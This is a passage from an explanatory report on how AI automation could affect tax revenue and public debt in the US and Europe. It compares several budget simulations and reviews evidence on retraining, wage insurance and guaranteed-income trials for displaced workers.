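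A simplified example shows how the two unknowns interact. The economy starts with $60 of labor income and $40 of capital income. At the earlier illustrative tax rates of 30% on labor and 15% on capital, revenue is $24. AI then takes over work that paid $6, at almost no cost.

| What happens | Labor income | Capital income | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price, no new jobs | $54 | $46 | $23.10 | 23.1% |
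| Monopoly price, new jobs at the same pay | $60 | $46 | $24.90 | 23.5% |
| AI sold at cost, no new jobs | $54 | $40 | $22.20 | 23.6% |
| AI sold at cost, new jobs at the same pay | $60 | $40 | $24.00 | 24.0% |

Re-employment adds $1.80 to revenue whatever AI costs. Monopoly pricing adds only $0.90, because the vendor's profit bears half the tax that wages do.

Price and Suresh are more pessimistic than this example. They expect a recession-sized shock even if displaced workers find new jobs. Most households live on their wages, so people spend less while they look for work, and other businesses then sell less and pay less tax. The jobs at risk also yield an unusual amount of tax. By the method used earlier, the federal government collects $47,684 on a $150,000 salary and $11,470 on a $50,000 salary, so displacing one lawyer on the higher salary can cost the Treasury as much as displacing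 four clerks on the lower one.

The two rows with AI sold at cost show how deflation, a general fall in prices, would affect revenue. If nobody finds a new job, the economy produces as much as before but sells it for $94 instead of $100, so prices are 6% lower. Revenue drops to $22.20, the lowest figure in the table. But that amount buys about as much as $23.60 did before, which is more than the government can buy in the monopoly case without new jobs.

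Deflation does the most damage by making obligations fixed in dollars harder to meet. A debt of 100% of GDP rises to 106% without new borrowing, and Social Security benefits don't fall with prices. Price and Suresh also expect cheap AI to let newcomers undercut many existing firms. If this competition eliminated a tenth of the original $40 of capital income, revenue would fall by another $0.60.

The Federal Reserve probably wouldn't let this happen. It aims for 2% inflation and would cut interest rates if prices in general began to fall. Price and Suresh recommend monetary or fiscal action of this kind, though they warn that fiscal measures could add to the debt. If the action worked, legal advice and software would still get cheaper relative to everything else, but total spending in dollars would hold up, and so would much of the tax revenue.

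### Yale: more revenue, but more people to support

A July study by Iselin and Nunn, which TaxProf Blog quotes, estimated what the current tax system would collect in 2030 if AI sped up growth. Axios reports that revenue hardly changes if the boost to growth is slow. In the study's rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and labor's share of income falls. The revenue gain of up to $216 billion mentioned earlier is also 3.3% of the revenue in CBO's baseline, but the match is a coincidence. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

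These figures imply that revenue would rise in dollars but fall relative to GDP. If the economy would otherwise grow by about 1.8% a year, four years of growth at 3.3% would make it about 6% larger than it would have been, while revenue would be only 3.3% larger. Revenue that would otherwise have been 17.5% of GDP would then be about 17%. If income shares stayed fixed, revenue would be about 6.6% larger and would keep pace with the economy.

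Iselin and Nunn also find that, because the income tax is progressive, AI would raise more revenue if it made wages more unequal than if it made them more equal. If AI lowered the pay of accountants and programmers toward that of electricians, it would therefore reduce revenue even if total wages didn't change.

The $216 billion is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects in 2030, and it doesn't include the cost of helping displaced workers. The Budget Lab had estimated that cost in May with a small model of the economy. It assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the resulting federal debt in 2035:

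- 118% of GDP with no AI boom.
- 100.3% with the boom and full employment, about the same as today.
- About 108% if many people stop working and the government spends $5,500 a year on each displaced worker, in line with current unemployment benefits.
- 112% if it spends about $42,000 on each, in line with what it spends on a retiree.

The loss of work costs the budget more than support for displaced workers does, although *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) takes these results to mean that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if the government abandoned those workers. The generous payment costs nearly $37,000 more per worker than the modest one, and the difference adds about 4 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP. At that rate, the modest payment adds only about 0.6 points. The debt would therefore reach about 107% of GDP even if displaced workers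 got nothing, mostly because fewer people would be producing and paying taxes.

The Budget Lab also warns that faster growth tends to raise interest rates, which would make the debt more expensive and offset part of the gain.

### Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner: thirty years of faster growth

Dynan and colleagues look much further ahead, starting from CBO's long-term projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They add further effects of AI to the small one CBO already includes. In three of their scenarios, AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and capital) by half a percentage point in most of the private economy, and in the fourth by a full point. The table shows the results if Congress doesn't change policy.

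| Who gets the gains from AI | Extra GDP after 30 years | Workers who lose their place | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | None | 136% |
| The top fifth of households | 16% | None | 126% |
| The top fifth, while some people lose their jobs | 16% | 2% | 126% |
| Capital owners in the top fifth | 35% | 6% | 126% |
| The same, if the gains bore the average tax on mixed labor and capital income | 35% | 6% | 81% |

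Debt is lower with AI in every case, but as Gordon and Patel stress, it would still rise even with strong growth. It ends up below today's level only in the final row, a variant of the fourth scenario.

When everyone gains in proportion, the debt is 39 points lower than in CBO's projection. Extra revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Growth pushes some people into higher tax brackets, but after three decades this raises revenue by just 0.14% of GDP a year. Another 7 points come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, which higher interest rates partly offset. The other 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP.

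Several rules and assumptions hold spending back. Social Security benefits rise only with prices once a worker has retired. If wages grow 1% a year faster than prices, a benefit that starts at 40% of the average wage falls to 33% after 20 years. If they grow 1.5% faster, it falls to 30%. When incomes rise, fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. CBO's method also assumes that changes in growth don't affect Medicare spending for the first ten years. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for areas such as defense, education and transport, rises only with prices for ten years and catches up with GDP growth after another five.

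These savings would occur only if Congress let discretionary spending fall relative to GDP. Defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past three decades, and other discretionary spending none over the past six. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that part of the improvement may be an illusion. Without the 30 points, faster growth would lower the debt in 2056 only from 175% to 166% of GDP.

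The debt falls by 49 points instead of 39 if all the gains go to the top fifth, because these households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. The result is the same when 2% of workers lose their jobs, but only because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labor. They don't add the cost of extra benefits for people without work.

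In the fourth scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth, but the debt again falls by only 49 points because all the additional income goes to capital and is taxed at 15%. If that income were taxed at 25.9%, the debt would fall by 94 points. The lower tax rate on capital therefore cuts the debt reduction by nearly half.

Even the 49-point figure may be too high if AI mainly replaces knowledge workers. The simulation applies the lower tax rate only to additional income, although some existing wages would also become capital income. Dynan and colleagues leave this out because displaced workers might be low-paid and pay little tax anyway. But if the 6% of workers displaced earned average pay, and labor received 60% of GDP at the start, the omitted revenue loss would be about 0.3% of GDP a year by the end of the simulation. If they earned twice the average, it would be at least 0.6%.

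Support would cost more. Six percent of a labor force of about 170 million is roughly 10 million people. At the $42,000 a year in Yale's generous case, supporting them would cost about $430 billion a year, or 1.3% of today's GDP.

### Europe: public services that cost more as wages rise

European governments tax labor heavily and pay directly for most health care and education. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, simulate what AI would do to the budgets of all 27 EU countries. They extend the earlier revenue formula to include spending:

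deficit/GDP = sE − tL·sL − tK·(1 − sL) − tC·(1 − sE) − other

Here sE is spending on public services as a share of GDP, and tC is the tax rate on private consumption. "Other" covers the remaining taxes minus pensions, cash benefits and other spending, which Bastani and colleagues hold constant as a share of GDP. The deficit excludes interest on public debt. (They measure everything relative to value added, which is nearly the same as GDP.)

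AI can change the deficit through the labor share or through public services. Each percentage point of income that moves from labor to capital widens the deficit by tL − tK points, the difference between the tax rates on labor and capital income. Each percentage point that public services shrink relative to the economy narrows it by 1 + tC points, where tC is the consumption tax rate, because the government saves the money and collects consumption tax when people spend it on something else.

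Public services tend to become more expensive relative to other things as an economy grows, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose wages are 80% of a hospital's costs and 50% of a manufacturer's. If wages rise by 10% and neither automates anything, the hospital's costs rise by 8% and the manufacturer's by 5%. The gap grows if the manufacturer can also automate faster. Hospitals may automate more slowly because patients want to see a person or the law requires one.

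In the main simulation, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. Investors supply as much capital as firms want at a constant return. Wages and output rise, but labor's share of income falls. The effect on the deficit depends on what governments do about public services.

If services follow public demand, output grows by 12% and services grow by 11.3%. The deficit widens by nearly 1% of GDP. Rising service costs account for less than 0.1 points of this, and almost all the rest comes from the smaller share of income going to labor. If the government instead provides the same services as before, output grows by 14%, service spending falls by about 2 points relative to GDP, and the deficit narrows by 1.5 points. Public services could grow by 7.3%, more slowly than the economy, without widening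 the deficit.

The results also suggest how much more heavily Europe taxes labor than capital. Since the private sector is much larger than public services, labor's share of income must fall by between 4 and 5 percentage points. For this to widen the deficit by about 0.9 points, the tax rate on labor must be roughly 20 points higher than the rate on capital. With the 11-point gap that Dynan and colleagues use for rich American households, the same shift would widen the deficit by only about half a point. The gap in tax rates also explains most of the variation within Europe. When services follow demand, the deficit widens more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

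The results depend on the assumptions about capital. If the amount of capital is fixed, the effects on the deficit have the same signs but are smaller, and wages fall instead of rising. If foreigners supply all the new capital, the deficit widens even when governments freeze services. The owners spend their income abroad, so European governments collect no consumption tax on it, and they collect no capital income tax either if only the owner's home country taxes that income. Many European firms will buy AI from American vendors, so this case deserves as much attention as the main one.

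Bastani and colleagues also assume that cash benefits grow as fast as GDP. If benefits rose only with prices or wages, the saving would more than cover the wider deficit in every EU-wide scenario, at the expense of pensioners and other recipients. The simulations leave out any increase in unemployment, which would raise spending. AI that helps people work faster without replacing them could narrow the deficit, as long as it helps public-sector workers such as nurses and teachers more than workers in the private sector.

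### ITIF: how far the labor share would have to fall

Long asks how far labor's share would have to fall before the US government collected fewer dollars than it did in 2023, when the labor share was 57% and revenue was $4.7 trillion. Long assumes that GDP grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024 and subtracts 17 cents of revenue for each dollar that labor loses. The labor share would have to drop to about 52% within a year to cut revenue. For revenue to stay below its 2023 level, the share would have to keep falling, reaching about 21% by the tenth year. Long regards this as close to implausible because the labor share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

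The result follows almost entirely from the growth rate. If g is growth,

fall in labor share needed = (revenue/GDP ÷ tL) × g/(1 + g)

Revenue is about 17% of GDP and tL is also 17%, so the first term is about 1. The labor share therefore has to fall by slightly fewer percentage points than the percentage by which the economy grows. Dollar GDP grew by about 4.5% a year over the period, which gives a fall of 4.3 percentage points. Long lowers the labor share in steps of one point, so its answer is a share of 52%.

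More than half of that growth is inflation, which also raises what the government pays for salaries, medicines and fuel. With real growth of 2%, a fall of about 2 points would be enough to reduce what revenue can buy.

A government also needs more revenue than it collected ten years ago. Suppose the labor share falls gradually from 57% to 47% over ten years. By Long's method, the tax base hasn't eroded, because revenue rises by 40%, to about $6.6 trillion. But if spending needs grow as fast as the economy, the government needs $7.3 trillion and is more than $700 billion a year short. Long's test can't detect this shortfall, which is the kind of erosion most of the other researchers worry about.

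Long's other simplification works against the argument by counting the tax lost on wages but not the tax on the same money once it becomes profit. If that profit were taxed at 15%, the government would lose only 2 cents on each dollar that moved from wages to profit, and the labor share would have to fall by about 37 percentage points in a year to reduce revenue. However, the 17% tax rate on wages is too low for well-paid office workers. If the lost wages had been taxed at 25.9% and the profit at 15%, revenue would fall once the labor share dropped by about 7 points, to 50%. The two corrections nearly cancel out, and Long's conclusion about revenue in dollars still holds.

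On Long's method, revenue would not fall even under a much more dramatic forecast. In the extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and growth reaches 15% a year. Even if growth averaged only 5% over the four years, labor's share would have to fall by almost 18 points to reduce revenue. But with an 11-point gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, the 15-point fall would still leave the government with about 1.6% of GDP a year less than if labor's share had held steady. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed at the time.

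### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

The table puts the assumptions side by side. The Yale Budget Lab has two rows because it published two separate studies.

| Simulation | Growth | Work | Tax on income that goes to capital | Public spending | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Suresh | Weaker if people lose their pay | AI replaces 10% or all of it | Current law | Revenue only | Revenue falls; corporate rates would have to double to match labor taxes |
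| Yale, July 2026 | 3.3% a year | Labor share falls | Current law | Revenue only | Up to $216 billion more revenue in 2030 |
| Yale, May 2026 | Productivity up 2.5% a year | Full employment, or many people stop working | Lighter than on labor, noted as a risk | Includes support for displaced workers | Debt of 100% to 112% of GDP in 2035, instead of 118% |
| Dynan and colleagues | GDP 16% to 35% higher after 30 years | Up to 6% of workers displaced | 15% in the capital scenario | Lags behind GDP | Debt lower by 39 to 49 points of GDP |
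| Bastani and colleagues | Output up 12% to 14% | Everyone finds work | Lower than on labor | Follows demand, or frozen | Deficit wider by nearly 1 point, or narrower by 1.5 |
| Long | Past average | Most displaced workers find new jobs | None counted | Not counted | Revenue falls only if the labor share drops to 52% in a year |

Over the first few years, whether displaced workers find new jobs has the largest effect on the budget. Price and Suresh get their bleakest results when these workers stay out of work, and in Yale's May study the loss of work reduces the improvement in debt by about 7 points. Bastani and colleagues assume there is no unemployment, and Dynan and colleagues assume the missing labor is replaced. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) considers permanently higher unemployment highly unlikely but still expects the adjustment to be painful and expensive. Simulations that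 leave out the cost of adjustment are therefore too optimistic about the transition, even if their long-run results prove right.

Whether revenue falls in dollars depends largely on growth. In the European simulation, output grows by more than 2% for every percentage point that labor's share falls, about twice the growth needed under Long's formula to keep revenue from falling. Revenue therefore rises, but by a smaller percentage than output. The same happens in the Yale study from July. Growth would help less if firms adopted AI that barely saved money, or if investment didn't keep up. In Price and Suresh's bad cases, people lose their pay and the economy gains little.

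Prices matter mainly because they change the ratio of debt to GDP. Only Price and Suresh make deflation a central concern. If prices fell by 6% and the government's revenue and spending fell in proportion, debt in Dynan and colleagues' capital scenario would rise from 126% of GDP to about 134%.

The tax rate on capital is the main uncertainty over the longer run. If all the new income were ordinary returns on new investments, which Dynan and colleagues assume are taxed at 10% before allowing for evasion, the debt would fall by roughly 20 points instead of 49. If it all came from existing assets and unusually high profits, which they assume are taxed at 28%, the debt would fall by nearly 80 points. A few very profitable AI companies would therefore help the federal budget more than an enormous stock of data centers earning ordinary returns, although they would also concentrate wealth more.

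Foreign ownership is one reason US results don't carry over to other countries. Dynan and colleagues leave out international trade and finance, which probably matters less for the United States because it is home to most of the leading AI companies. But in the European simulation, foreign ownership turns a smaller deficit into a larger one even when governments freeze services.

Assumptions about spending can also reverse a result. They account for 30 of the 39 points in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, and in Europe they determine whether the deficit narrows or widens. Governments could hold down spending on services while the economy grows, but people would still want more health care and education. Bastani and colleagues note that private providers might meet some of that demand. Families would then pay for it themselves, which would help the budget but not lower the cost of care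 or teaching.

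## Program evaluations: retraining, wage insurance and cash payments

The budget simulations depend heavily on whether displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay. Economists have found that experienced workers who lose a job in a mass layoff usually earn much less for many years. Retraining and wage insurance have both raised earnings, but the yearly gains fade. People given unconditional cash have worked slightly less or about as much as before, though no trial has paid everyone in a country enough to live on.

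### What a lost job costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used 13 years of Pennsylvania payroll records to compare people who left a firm between 1980 and 1986, after working there since at least 1974, with similar people who kept their jobs. Those who left a firm in serious decline went on earning about 25% less a year than they otherwise would have. Their pay had often begun to fall before they left. Losses were also large for workers outside manufacturing and for those who found jobs at similar firms.

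Work was hard to find in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when the western half of the state had double-digit unemployment. But workers who lost their jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession were also still earning 16% less than comparable workers five years later. The Pennsylvania figure also excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, including people who gave up work altogether.

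If the worker earning $150,000 in the earlier example permanently lost 25% of that salary, the federal government would collect about $33,100 a year in tax instead of $47,700, a drop of 31%. Over 20 years, it would lose roughly $290,000.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in their next job rather than to the months without one. Unemployment insurance helps only while they are out of work.

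Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which they measured by the growth in employers' demands for computer and software skills in each occupation. Earnings fell most for workers from occupations where these demands grew fastest between 2007 and 2017, according to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations where they could still use their old ones. AI could harm workers in a different way, because firms might need fewer accountants even if those accountants master every new program.

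Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania workers to death records and found that losing a job raised the risk of death in the following year by 50% to 100% for men with long service. For a man with a 0.4% risk, that would mean an increase to between 0.6% and 0.8%. Twenty years later, the yearly risk was still 10% to 15% higher.

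### Places recovered from Chinese imports, but many workers didn't

American factories faced much more competition from China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied the areas that this competition hit hardest and, separately, the people who had been working there in 2000. The areas kept losing manufacturing jobs for two decades, but by 2019 they had gained more jobs in other industries than they had lost in manufacturing.

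Former factory workers moving into other industries accounted for only 6% of the growth in non-manufacturing jobs, according to the NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025). Employers mostly hired young adults who had been below working age in 2001 and immigrants taking their first American job. The former factory workers were more likely than similar people elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another area. Displaced telephone operators had also fared worse than the generation after them.

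The new jobs also paid less. About 62% of the net growth in employment was in the lowest-paid third of jobs, so an area could regain all its jobs without regaining its tax base. Autor and colleagues cite research that found import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the years up to 2007.

Job losses from AI may be less concentrated in particular towns, since most places have offices. A laid-off analyst might live closer to employers who are still hiring. But if many employers automate the same work at once, neither living near them nor moving to another city will help much.

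### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The U.S. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and let it lapse in 2022. Economists have studied it more than any other American program of its kind.

To get help, a group of workers, or their employer or union, had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If so, the workers could apply to their state for the benefits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). The government paid for training, and once regular unemployment benefits ran out, it kept paying the same weekly amount to people in training. A worker could receive the two kinds of payment for up to 130 weeks in total. People aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead.

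The program rarely reached most of the people it was meant for. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in its first six years (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, approvals rose, covering nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15%. Office workers had even less access, because Congress did not let service workers qualify until 2009, and new groups of them lost eligibility again in July 2021.

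Workers who lost their jobs after June 30, 2022 can't get TAA. By December 2024, the Department of Labor had 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers that it had no authority to investigate, according to the United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Leibenluft concludes that help for displaced workers shouldn't be a bargaining chip, because Congress had repeatedly extended TAA to win votes for trade deals and stopped extending it when the deals stopped.

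### What retraining achieved

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites four evaluations that found TAA ineffective. The most recent, from 2012, compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. But it covered people laid off shortly before the Great Recession. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) points out that participants would have finished training during the recession, while many in the comparison group had probably found jobs before it.

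Hyman used a more convincing comparison, based on the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others and petitions were assigned to them almost at random. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers and estimates that those who entered the program gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who hadn't retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest mainly from being employed more often.

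By the tenth year, however, participants earned no more per year than non-participants. The gain faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman thinks it faded because the skills taught had become obsolete. Most courses led to vocational qualifications and took less time than a typical college degree.

In the counties with the highest unemployment, training made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. Few factory workers moved or changed industry after the surge in Chinese imports, and few received Trade Adjustment Assistance.

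The full package cost $50,000 over two years, with training at $10,000 a year and extended benefits at $15,000 a year. If the extra earnings were taxed at 25%, the government would recover $12,500. Hyman estimates the yearly return on the whole investment, counting gains to both workers and the government, at between 0% and 9.1%. The true return could be higher, because the estimate includes approved workers who never used the program. The estimate also applies to borderline petitions, which a different investigator might have decided differently.

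### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under TAA,

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

The payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one received $5,000 a year. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing. The figures in the table are for a worker who finds the new job quickly and stays in it for two years.

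| Old pay | New pay | Pay lost over two years | Total payment | Part of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | 5% |
| $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |

Wage insurance makes a low offer more attractive, so people have reason to search harder and accept a job sooner. But they may settle for a bad one. Until a worker reaches the limit, each extra $1,000 of pay in the new job reduces the payment by $500.

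Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just over 50, who could get wage insurance, with workers just under 50, who couldn't. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which may draw some people out of work, so the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions had failed. Those workers couldn't get wage insurance at any age, so any difference at 50 had to come from other rules, and the researchers subtracted it.

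Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the two years after their layoff than workers who were slightly too young to qualify. Over four years, the eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than the younger group, which averaged $68,630. Nearly all the gain came from returning to work sooner. By the end of the four years, the two groups were equally likely to have a job.

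Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs. Eligible workers were also no more likely to change industries, though some supporters of wage insurance had hoped they would be. Because the younger, ineligible workers could still get training and extended benefits, the results show what wage insurance added to the rest of TAA. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier comparison in Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

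The researchers calculate that wage insurance more than paid for itself. At a 25% tax rate, $18,000 of extra earnings brings in $4,500 in tax, and people who return to work sooner claim less in unemployment benefits. The average recipient claimed about $5,600 in wage insurance, but many eligible workers claimed nothing, so the cost per eligible worker was lower.

A much larger wage insurance program might not do as well. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If most applicants had wage insurance, some employers might pay less and let the government make up half the difference. Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other people would have filled. Programs in Canada and Germany had smaller or unclear effects, partly because of their conditions. Canada required people to find a full-time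 job within 26 weeks, and Germany required them to apply before they started the new job.

Dynan and colleagues ask whether it is fair for wage insurance to pay two people in the same $40,000 job different amounts because one of them used to earn more. They suggest funding the insurance with a tax on all workers, as with other social insurance, so that recipients would have paid for their protection.

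### Would these programs help knowledge workers?

Wage insurance would need much higher limits to help most knowledge workers. Without any limits, the worker whose salary fell from $150,000 to $100,000 would receive $25,000 a year. The federal government would collect $28,470 in tax on the new salary, which is more than it would pay out, so it would gain if the worker would otherwise have stayed unemployed. If the worker would have taken the job anyway, the $25,000 would be an added cost. In both cases, the payment would go to someone who earns more than most taxpayers.

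Unlike retraining, wage insurance has the advantage that nobody has to predict which skills employers will want. That matters if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Suppose the same worker could take the $100,000 job at once, or train for two years and then earn $130,000. Training would cost $200,000 in lost pay, and the worker would need almost seven years at the higher salary to recover it, even if the course were free. If AI took over the new job after five years, the worker would have done better not to train.

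Ordinary government training programs in the United States have had mixed results. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomized trials of a more successful type, sector-focused programs, which train people for particular jobs that local employers need to fill. These programs screen applicants, teach them workplace behavior as well as job skills, and support them throughout. Participants' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher, mainly because they got better-paid jobs.

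But those programs mostly served people on low wages, for whom a job in health care or computer support was a step up. A lawyer who earns $150,000 has few better-paid jobs to train for. Some programs also taught skills that AI now has. Per Scholas in New York, one of the most successful, trained people for computer support, and AI models can now answer many of the questions that support staff used to handle.

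It is less clear how long training should last. Dynan and colleagues favor short courses, so that people can start work quickly and retrain later if they need to. But Hyman found that the gains from TAA faded only where training was short. Longer training might give people lasting skills, such as nursing, but it costs more and is riskier because AI could change the occupation before they finish. Workers may also reject sensible retraining if it doesn't fit how they see themselves. In a study of Italian job seekers that Dynan and colleagues cite, retraining worked better when it matched people to occupations that suited their identity.

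As a share of GDP, American governments spend less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies on training and employment services, so the country could afford to experiment.

### Can aid go only to people who lose their jobs to AI?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed a lot of judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of new technology. The effects of AI would be harder to isolate. An employer might lay off ten people after losing a customer, then use AI to avoid rehiring them when demand recovered. Graduates who can't find a first job would have no layoff for an investigator to examine.

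The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to workers displaced by technology. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would submit information about their own layoffs. Using a list would be quicker than investigating each employer, but it would cover some people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology and exclude those in occupations that officials hadn't yet added.

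As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could limit wage insurance to workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, worked in declining occupations or took new jobs that pay much less, whether or not AI was responsible. They warn that covering every layoff would cost more and might distort hiring in industries that are doing well.

A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 avoids the problem by expanding unemployment insurance for everyone. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Because that threshold depends on overall unemployment, it might not be reached even if work for translators or junior programmers collapsed. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also includes a "transition wage program" for people who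 retrain.

### Trials of a guaranteed income

Cash programs can pay people without establishing why they lost a job. OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials, funded partly by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years to spend however they liked. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas and Illinois.

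In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. In a later version of the paper, the estimated fall in participation is nearly 4 points. Recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower, or about 12 cents less for each dollar they received. They spent much of the extra time on leisure and didn't find better jobs on average.

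The cash payments reduced recipients' stress and made food easier to afford in the first year, but these gains had largely disappeared by the second. The payments didn't measurably improve physical health, although recipients spent more on medical care.

In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people picked at random from across the country. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, so people who stayed unemployed were hardly better off. Unlike the benefit, it continued in full if recipients took a job, and they didn't have to prove that they were looking for one.

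Recipients worked an average of 78 days in the year from November 2017, six days more than the comparison group. This small difference is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people in early 2018. Recipients also rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, while the comparison group rated theirs at 6.8. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, so respondents may not have been typical.

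The two trials' findings on work are compatible. The American participants received additional income and used some of it to work less. The Finnish participants received about the same amount as before, with fewer conditions, and their behavior hardly changed.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid almost all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the royalties and similar payments from oil and mining companies to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The dividend comes from the fund's investment returns. It has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, and was $1,000 in 2025.

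Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with employment in a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend before 1982. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less because they had more money, while others found jobs because residents spent their dividends at local businesses.

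Alaska's dividend is too small to replace a wage. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. A national fund that paid out 5% a year, roughly the share Alaska withdraws, would have to hold $6.8 trillion to cover that, or about a fifth of annual GDP.

The payment also depends partly on politics. When oil revenue fell in 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Since 2018, the state has also used the fund's returns to pay for public services, so legislators must choose each year between larger dividends and more money for schools.

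### A permanent payment to everyone

A three-year trial can't show how people would behave if the payments never ended. Few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month, because they would struggle to return to it afterward. With a lifetime guarantee, more people might retire early or never start a demanding career. Others might use the security to study or start a business, which could raise their earnings later.

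The trials also didn't raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments. Giving $12,000 a year to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or 60% of federal revenue in fiscal 2026. The taxes needed to fund this could affect work and investment more than the payments themselves would. Payments to everyone might also push up rents or force employers to pay more for unpleasant jobs, but a thousand recipients spread over two states were too few to have either effect. Alaska's dividend covers a whole state and has lasted for decades, but it is too small to reveal much about payments that people could live on.

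The most important difference for AI is the demand for labor. Someone who stops looking for work leaves a job unfilled when employers are short of staff, but if jobs are scarce, someone else takes it, so generous support does less harm. Dynan and colleagues cite research that supports higher unemployment benefits when jobs are scarce for this reason. A guaranteed income might therefore reduce output less after mass automation than the OpenResearch results suggest. It would also have to replace far more income, since $1,000 a month is 8% of a lost $150,000 salary.

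No trial has tested how a basic income would affect employers' decisions to automate. In the model of the AI layoff trap, a basic income leaves those decisions unchanged, but it could give employers a reason to automate more if it forced them to raise wages.

### Do people want work as well as income?

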